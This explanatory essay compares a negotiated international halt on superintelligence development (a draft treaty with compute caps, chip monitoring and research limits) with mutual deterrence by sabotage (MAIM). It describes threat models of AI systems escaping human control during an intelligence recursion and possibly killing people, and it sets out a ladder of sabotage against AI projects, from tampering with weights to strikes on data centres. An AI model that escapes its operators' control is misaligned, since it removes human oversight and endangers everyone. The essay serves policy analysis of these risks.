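# Negotiated halts and deterrence by sabotage as strategies for superintelligence

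## Why would states want to stop a rival from building superintelligence?

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, hacking, military planning and the design of better AI. Nobody has built it, but several large companies say they intend to. Most of the developers close enough to try are in the United States or China, so who builds it first, and how carefully, has become an issue between those two states. Two papers propose very different ways to keep either of them from rushing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt the dangerous work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage can hold rivals back, and to some extent already does.

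The two proposals share a starting point. A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether the project goes well or badly.

### If the project succeeds, and if it fails

If a rival builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, other states may fear that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state could resist it, even one with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a milder outcome, in which the leader can subdue other states in most ways but their nuclear weapons still deter it.

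The leader has to break nuclear deterrence to get from the milder outcome to the monopoly. That deterrence depends on enough of a country's submarines and mobile launchers surviving a surprise attack for it to strike back. AI would remove this ability if it could track the submarines, pinpoint the launchers or run an effective missile defence, but all of these capabilities are guesses. Missile defence in particular has a poor record, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recount how the US Strategic Defense Initiative spent heavily during the Cold War without producing an impermeable shield. Their stronger argument is that a superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, so other states would have to worry about inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

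Not everyone believes such a lead would last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes human-level AI as something competitors "can and will replicate", and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. The comparison is fair, but four years is a long time to be vulnerable to a rival. During that monopoly, Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The further the leader can pull ahead in the meantime, the less reassuring it is that others could eventually catch up.

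The project could also end in loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop the AI system. It would then make little difference whose system it was. The worry arises because an automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers (the model's "weights") that determine how the system behaves. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can tell from the weights how a system will act in an unfamiliar situation, or edit a chosen goal into them. If a system far more capable than people had goals that didn't include human survival, it might kill everyone to prevent interference or as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

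Experts disagree a good deal about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but a government that puts the chance at even a few per cent has a reason to care what happens in a rival's data centres.

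People can also lose control of AI gradually, as armies and companies hand over decisions until they can't take them back, or because one person releases an unsafe system on purpose. For relations between states, a sudden loss of control matters most.

### Intelligence recursion and the chips it needs

An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. The term doesn't cover people using AI to help with their research. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a company that has one AI doing world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and copies it 10,000 times. In theory, the company then has the labour of a million top researchers (100 × 10,000) working around the clock.

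Research wouldn't go a million times faster, since researchers also need computers for experiments and have to wait for the results. But even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Scher and colleagues note that in about five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. At ten times the pace, the same progress would take six months.

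A recursion makes both dangers worse. It can turn a small lead into a very large one. If a state starts three months before its rival and runs at tenfold speed, it will have made thirty months of ordinary progress by the time the rival starts. A recursion also leaves people little chance to check each new design before that design is working on the next, and they cannot safely rehearse the later stages. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that in a recursion run at full speed, loss of control is "highly likely and the default", even with the best safeguards now available.

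Estimates of when AI could do this research on its own are rough. The independent forecasts that Scher and colleagues cited in 2025 had median dates from 2028 to 2033. The bloggers tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (December 2026) that recent evidence suggests shorter AI timelines than people had thought.

AI development depends on hardware. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is about sixteen times higher. More compute generally makes a better model, although improved algorithms get more out of the same compute every year. Doing this many operations takes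 thousands of specialised AI chips, and both arms inspectors and saboteurs would want to know where they are. The chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium in the nuclear age, a physical ingredient that governments can track and withhold.

### Racing towards something both sides fear

The American and Chinese governments have both voiced concern about the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). A government can be sincerely concerned and still keep developing AI, because the danger remains if only that government stops.

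Suppose two evenly matched states each run a project with a 10% chance of escaping control. If both go ahead, the chance that at least one project escapes is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If one state stops, the chance falls to 10%, but that state then faces a 90% chance that its rival has an obedient superintelligence while it has none. Racing instead raises the risk of catastrophe by nine percentage points but gives the state about a two-in-five chance of winning. The risk falls to zero only if both stop, and neither can bring that about alone. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and see it among companies too. They report that Elon Musk has explained taking part in the race by saying he believed it would happen anyway.

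How a leader responds to odds like these depends on whether they think losing to a rival is worse than losing control of AI. Some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red", meaning that defeat by the other side was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in an AI race could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control on the same reasoning. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. When Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, Compton said three in a million, which is less than one thirty-thousandth of a 10% risk.

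The United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at human level across all cognitive tasks). If so, Beijing might give up less in a halt than American talk of a race implies. This would reassure Washington only modestly, because governments tend to plan around what a rival could build. Chan also said that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

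Rivals of the United States also fear that it will build superintelligence first, perhaps with more cause. In Epoch AI's data, which run to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. On that record, the first superintelligence project that anyone needs to stop is more likely to be American.

### How much time would a lone halt buy?

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the frontier as it stood then. It is unclear how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence.

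The gap now looks shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before a given date a public proprietary model, whose weights the developer keeps, first matched the scores of the best models with freely downloadable weights on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. By this measure, the United States leads by about three months. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

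Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 onward, ranging from four to fourteen. In cybersecurity, which is relevant to sabotage, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, also Chinese, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The headline of Axios' July article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) looks exaggerated five months later. The article's more careful claim, that China can close a gap quickly even when American labs pull ahead again, has held up better.

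These figures are not quite enough to answer the question, because they all describe a world in which American labs keep going. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important gap is the one that would remain if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The larger the American part, the more a pause in America would slow China too.

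Some evidence suggests that this part is large. Chinese developers are short of compute at home. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship model (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses access to those overseas chips altogether.

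However, Asia Society notes that the gap shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its export controls. If the United States halted alone and prevented every leak, it might gain about a year instead of a few months, but Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe could take decades.

### Stopping the other side

A state that can't make itself safe by halting its own work on superintelligence may try to stop its rival's. The bluntest way is a preventive attack, which is meant to keep a rival from gaining a future advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

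Deterrence is meant to achieve the same result by threatening an attack, so that nobody has to carry it out. NATO's defence of West Germany in the Cold War is an example. NATO wanted to prevent a Soviet invasion, so the border was a red line, and crossing it would trigger a response. NATO kept troops and tanks in the country to make an invasion likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial. It also threatened nuclear strikes, so that Moscow would lose far more than it gained even if the invasion succeeded on the ground, which is deterrence by punishment. Either kind works only if the other side knows where the line is, believes the threat, and expects to be left alone if it stays behind the line. Such a line is much harder to draw in AI research than at a border, which is easy to see.

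This leaves two strategies, a negotiated halt and deterrence by sabotage. In a negotiated halt, states agree to stop AI development that could lead to superintelligence. They verify one another's compliance through inspections, chip tracking and intelligence work, and act together against anyone who breaks the rules. Deterrence by sabotage needs no agreement. Each state threatens to disrupt any rival project that tries to build superintelligence, by means ranging from covert hacking to missile strikes. Its best-known form is the condition that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

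One test of either strategy is stability, or whether states would keep to it in a crisis, when cheating or striking first looks tempting. Another is trust, since each strategy requires a government to rely on things about its rival that it can't fully check. The last is whether the two strategies are compatible. A threat of sabotage might help enforce a treaty, or it might make the treaty impossible to sign.

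## How is deterrence by sabotage supposed to work?

Under MAIM, a state holds back from building superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals have the means as well as the motive, since frontier AI depends on huge data centers that spies can find and hackers or missiles can reach. Each state therefore expects that a bid for superintelligence would cost a fortune and probably end in sabotage, so none of them tries.

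Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to deter mainly an intelligence recursion, not AI development as a whole. States could still sell AI services and use AI to help human researchers. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks said states could also keep competing over robots, drones and AI chips. He was open to superintelligence much later, if several states built it together or the builder clearly shared the benefits.

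### The escalation ladder

A maiming attack is any attack on a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options on an escalation ladder, a list of responses from mild to severe. Starting with a mild one gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether stronger measures are necessary.

The first step is espionage, since a state has to know what a rival is doing before it can decide whether to interfere. Hendrycks thinks spying on the United States is easy for China. He told Frazier that the country is "basically an open book" on AI, and that one undisclosed flaw in the chat software AI companies use would expose nearly everything happening inside those companies. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM argued that theft can partly substitute for sabotage, because a state that steals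 its rival's model has narrowed the gap that worried it.

The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a project's data, weights or software so that the finished model performs worse than it should. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so the developer may not be able to tell an attack from a bug.

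In an overt cyberattack, the attacker openly shuts down something the project needs, such as a data centre's cooling or power supply. Hendrycks would rather states didn't escalate beyond this. He wants the United States to prepare cyberattacks on foreign data centres and the power plants around them, so that it never has to use missiles. The next step in escalation is physical strikes on data centres, which he calls "pretty needless".

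Broader hostilities are at the top, where a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives a harsher list of possible attacks, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the severe options than the mild ones.

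The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are deterrence by denial. Near the top, where a state threatens unrelated targets, the strategy becomes deterrence by punishment, which usually carries a higher risk of escalation.

A state might need to threaten punishment because denial alone gives its rival little reason not to race. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state ends up in much the same position whether it halts its project or loses it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that racing has more drawbacks than it seems to. A racing state has to spend heavily on protection, which takes money from research, and it shows everyone that its intentions are hostile by refusing to negotiate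 or open its projects to view. These drawbacks would deter a cautious government, but they might not deter one that thinks it has a good chance of succeeding despite sabotage.

### Why it needs no treaty to begin

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition because states already have the motive, covered in the previous section, and the means to sabotage rivals' AI projects without any agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but only by spending time and money that it needs to keep up with competitors. States also don't need to set up new sabotage programmes, because their intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare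 to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 survey of possible AI regimes, agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, provided each side can see enough of the other's projects and has enough ability to sabotage them.

Governments may not behave this way yet. When the proposal came out in March 2025, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later and that he didn't think the idea was on China's radar. A month later, MIRI asked why nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, beyond export controls. Probably few leaders believed that superintelligence was close. Hendrycks expects more of them to believe this as AI improves. Until they do, the default is only that AI projects are vulnerable, which deters nobody unless leaders on both sides have noticed the vulnerability and care about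 it.

### Keeping the balance steady

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this condition to look after itself, and they propose several measures to keep it from sliding into war.

**A clear escalation ladder.** If a cyberattack disables a data centre's cooling, the victim has to work out whether this is a limited warning about one AI project or the start of a war. Governments are less likely to guess wrong if they have discussed the steps of escalation beforehand and each knows the other is ready to take them. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to tie their threats to especially risky work, such as a recursion. This would push a rival that was determined to continue towards safer methods.

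Hendrycks wants AI data centres built far from cities. The idea resembles the nuclear planners' principle of "city avoidance", under which each side aimed its weapons at military bases instead of cities. The easiest way to stop a data centre may be to disable the power plant next to it, but if that plant also supplies a city, people who have nothing to do with AI lose their electricity. If the data centre is isolated and has its own power, an attacker can disable it with little harm to anyone else.

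Hendrycks and colleagues want states to refrain from hardening their AI projects, which means protecting them against theft, cyberattack or physical attack, though most governments would consider such protection common sense. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A country with good enough defences could strike first and survive the retaliation, so both were safer if both remained vulnerable. Similarly, a state with a fortified data centre could pursue superintelligence without worrying about sabotage, and even a rumour of such a data centre might provoke an early attack.

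*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

But weak security lets in others besides superpowers. The same strategy includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says that developers must therefore guard model weights like classified intelligence. To satisfy both aims, a company's security would have to stop criminals and terrorists while leaving a superpower's spies some way in. That is an odd goal, though Hendrycks seems to think companies will end up with such security anyway, because security good enough to stop a superpower would take many years and might mean dismissing their many Chinese researchers.

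Threats work on governments that want to survive, but they might not deter a terrorist group or a reckless regime. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to track AI chips and stop them from being smuggled. Hendrycks expects the United States and China to cooperate on this, since neither gains if extremists get AI that can help them make biological weapons.

A data centre that answers consumers' questions can look much like one running an intelligence recursion, so a nervous state might attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of a maiming attack to demand inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory.

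MIRI finds this circular. A state threatens to attack if its rival crosses a red line, but without inspections it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it. To get inspectors in, it would have to make a broader threat, which starts to look like blackmail. If espionage is as easy as Hendrycks says, the state can avoid this problem by having spies supply the first evidence and inspectors check it. But this stops working if the rival improves its security, which is when inspections would be needed most.

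**AI-assisted inspection.** Human inspectors who read a company's code might leak its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could instead read the code and commands on site and report only a verdict, such as whether the facility is building a forbidden model. They admit that this is speculative. Each government would also need to be confident that the other hadn't tampered with the inspecting system, which is hard when nobody can read an AI's intentions from its weights. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja thought that newer research on such checks looked promising but was still at an early stage.

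Several of these measures need the rival's consent. The superpowers negotiated the ABM and Open Skies treaties, for example. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this need, writing that the minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaty but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM combines two claims, which Wildeford and Delaney complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* blurs. The descriptive claim is that states will threaten and sabotage one another's projects, and that this will stop anyone from racing to superintelligence. The normative claim is that states should preserve their mutual vulnerability because it is the safest path available. A person can accept either claim without the other. An American hawk might expect Chinese sabotage and want to defeat it, while someone who favors MAIM might doubt that it will come about unless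 governments work to establish it.

Delaney later broke the descriptive claim into three premises, taking the United States as the leader in AI:

1. China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence.
2. If so, China sabotages American AI development.
3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a 70% chance and the other two 60% each, for a combined chance of about 25%. One reader of the review gave them 90%, 95% and 70%, or about 60% overall, but was counting mainly on mild sabotage such as hacking. Another thought even 70% was too high for the first premise, because Chinese technology executives could always assure the party leadership that they were only a little behind.

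These are personal guesses based on a fairly low bar. Delaney counts the second premise as true if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, which would matter but is far from preventing superintelligence. Delaney separately asks whether a MAIM regime would stay stable for the years or decades that safe development might take.

Judging the normative claim requires comparing possible futures. Delaney sketches one in which sabotage leads to nuclear war, one in which it leads to a long joint slowdown, and one in which China doesn't interfere and the United States races ahead alone. The risks worth taking depend on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help make superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of military strikes to get one, but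 not if they fear nuclear war above all.

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would build data centres in remote places and leave them open to foreign spies. People who would rather the United States raced to build superintelligence would instead harden data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this second approach risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination on red lines and escalation.

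The forecast also gets weaker as AI projects get harder to sabotage, so more depends on the recommendation. The defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article acknowledged this, saying that states might have to keep their computing centralised, disclose how much they have and what it is doing, and choose not to fortify it. One state could impose part of this alone, for instance by threatening to attack a large underground data centre while its rival was still building it, but the rest requires agreement between states.

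### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could still destroy it. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made this work. They find that MAIM lacks four and that the other three are uncertain.

| What made nuclear deterrence work | Does MAIM have it? | Wildeford and Delaney's reason |
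|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | No | AI advances gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike |
| Visible attacks | No | A state could hide its project, and outsiders could misjudge what its AI can do |
| Clear attribution | No | AI could imitate another country's methods or attack with no clear operator |
| Retaliation that survives a first strike | Uncertain | Nobody knows what defences future AI attacks could break |
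| Retaliation that succeeds | Uncertain | Developers could rebuild, move or disperse their computing |
| Weapons that stay under control | Uncertain | Advanced AI might escape its operators |
| Mutual understanding | No | Governments do not yet think in terms of MAIM |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to disable a project before its owner can use it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid. They also say that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something more verifiably stable, whereas MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for generations.

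If MAIM is preemption, the objection about whether a state could retaliate after a first strike doesn't apply. Most of the attribution objection also fails, because sabotage sets a project back whether or not the victim learns who did it. In addition, Wildeford and Delaney were worried about attacks carried out by AI, while MAIM is about attacks on AI projects.

Attribution still matters when sabotage is meant as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, early and mild attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival will only understand this if it knows that it was attacked and by whom. If the sabotage is covert and engineers blame a bug for the failed training run, the project loses time but its owner doesn't learn that it crossed a line.

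The risk of losing control of a superintelligence fits into MAIM more easily than Wildeford and Delaney's list suggests, since it is one of the reasons for sabotage. Even allies might want to stop a project whose AI could escape its makers' control. But the risk also makes a single failure of deterrence more serious, because if a superintelligence then escapes, there may be no second chance to restore deterrence.

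The other four objections still apply, and preemption makes two of them more serious. Preemption has to stop the project, whereas retaliation only has to do terrible damage, so it matters a great deal whether maiming attacks would work. The preempting state also has to recognise an unfinished project as dangerous, which is harder than spotting missiles in flight. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal underestimates this difficulty. MAIM's defender in the comments conceded that poor visibility and unreliable attacks make it less stable than MAD, but added that neither was a pressing problem while security was terrible and there were few frontier data centres.

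Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer the objection about red lines. They offer the intelligence recursion as a usable line, and argue that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. This is a fair answer to the claim that a red line must be exact. It helps less against a rival that moves towards full automation in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

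The lack of mutual understanding may be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sees little sign so far that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden moment of strategic defeat. The reply seems to have had some effect on Delaney, who accepts in a later review that the argument for MAIM can stand without the nuclear analogy. Delaney also omits the objections about attribution and surviving retaliation, but keeps those about red lines, escalation and failed attacks.

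Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, has a deeper objection to the comparison. He writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because MAD kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, while MAIM depends on first strikes working. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree with this description, since they call MAIM preemption themselves. They disagree with Mazarr about what to do in response, mainly about hardening.

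The Cold War has precedents for both sides. Under the ABM Treaty, the superpowers left most of their cities open to missiles but kept protecting their retaliatory weapons in hardened silos and hidden submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a fortified data centre like a missile shield, which would free its owner from deterrence. Mazarr treats it more like a silo. He argues that rivals won't be tempted to attack a data centre they can't disable, so he recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War to argue for a more resilient AI ecosystem.

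The right comparison depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one side could impose its will on the other. In that case, well-protected data centres would mostly keep both countries in the competition. But if AIs doing AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, a data centre that no rival could sabotage would be much more dangerous than a missile silo.

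## How would a negotiated halt work?

In a negotiated halt, states would open their data centres to inspectors instead of leaving them exposed to attack. The fullest public plan is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles in treaty language, with notes on precedents from nuclear and chemical arms control. Scher and colleagues regard its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

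The draft caps the compute that anyone may use to train a model, puts most AI chips where inspectors can see them, and restricts research that would let developers build more capable models with less compute. The United States and China would run the agreement together and bring in other states over time.

### Limits on training

The rules for a training run depend on how much compute it uses and on whether the developer is building a new model or modifying one that predates the agreement.

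| Compute used | New model | Further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The ban covers training runs well below the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow, and GPT-5 more than sixty times. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove intent.

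A limit on training compute is more practical than a limit on what a model can do. Developers can estimate compute before a run starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. Developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Limiting capability would otherwise make more sense, since compute tracks it only roughly and better data or algorithms can make up for less compute.

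Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI admits that its limit is a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP won't be enough with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the sensible thing is to brake. The limit may therefore be much lower than necessary, in which case the world would miss out on some useful and harmless models. MIRI also wanted a margin because it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, by which time better methods would have made a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable. That period began in November 2026, so the margin is already shrinking.

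Older models get a tighter limit because many of them are already over the main one. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of these. Governments can't take the weights back, but they can stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve the models.

### Finding and watching the chips

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just below the monitoring threshold could run modest experiments but would need a very long time to train a forbidden model.

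Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

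Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs transmission lines that satellites can see. To find smaller clusters, governments would use sales records, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers. They might also inspect every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption.

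Scher and colleagues hope to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They think monitoring the smallest covered clusters could take two years to arrange, which seems inconsistent with the 120-day deadline in their own draft. Since a few large facilities hold most AI chips, inspectors could still cover most of the world's capacity quickly. But many chips could remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

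New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the main processors. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would have more sites to monitor as China's domestic chip industry grows. Taiwan's disputed status also complicates inspections, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft proposes a similar arrangement.

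Members could buy chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members, which would give states a reason to join. The United States and China could also cap the world's yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips for a breakout, a rush to develop a forbidden capability before others can react.

At the declared sites, inspectors would need to tell training apart from inference, which means running a finished model. Chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions, so slow connections between groups of chips would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Operators could also declare what their chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work to see if the results matched. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

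These methods are immature. Scher warned that limits on connections might fail if developers got better at training across scattered sites. A project MIRI published in July 2026 was still investigating such limits. Until the technology improves, the draft relies on on-site inspectors.

### Restricting research

A cap on compute would not stay effective for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model that once took 243 times as much compute, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the improvement might be as much as 60-fold a year. If so, one year could bring a model like GPT-5 roughly within the limit.

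The draft therefore restricts research into more capable or much cheaper general-purpose AI, training methods that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a model on medical scans might also be a better way to train a chatbot.

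American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations to check that nobody was breaking the research ban. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a handful of people trying a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice, and Scher called verification of the research ban "one of our big question marks".

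American courts might also object. The closest precedent for a ban of this kind is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone came up with it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the workings of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could consider whether the law violated free speech. Nobody knows whether courts would uphold a similar law for AI.

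### Who decides, and how to leave

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to approve any action. A technical body would handle the details, such as the training limits and the list of approved methods. Its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

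A state that suspects another of hiding a data centre could request a challenge inspection, a search at short notice. If the council agreed, the suspected state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

Because the council decides by consensus, the inspection procedure is weakest against the two states most able to build superintelligence. China could veto a US request to inspect a suspicious site in China, and the United States could likewise veto a Chinese request. A veto would look like an admission of guilt, though, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence agencies.

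An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposed a new international agency and a council of fifteen states that could order an inspection by majority vote. The United States and China would both have had to accept that other countries could outvote them on their own security. The newer draft is probably easier for them to sign, but its inspections are weaker.

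An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also permits members to use force as a last resort.

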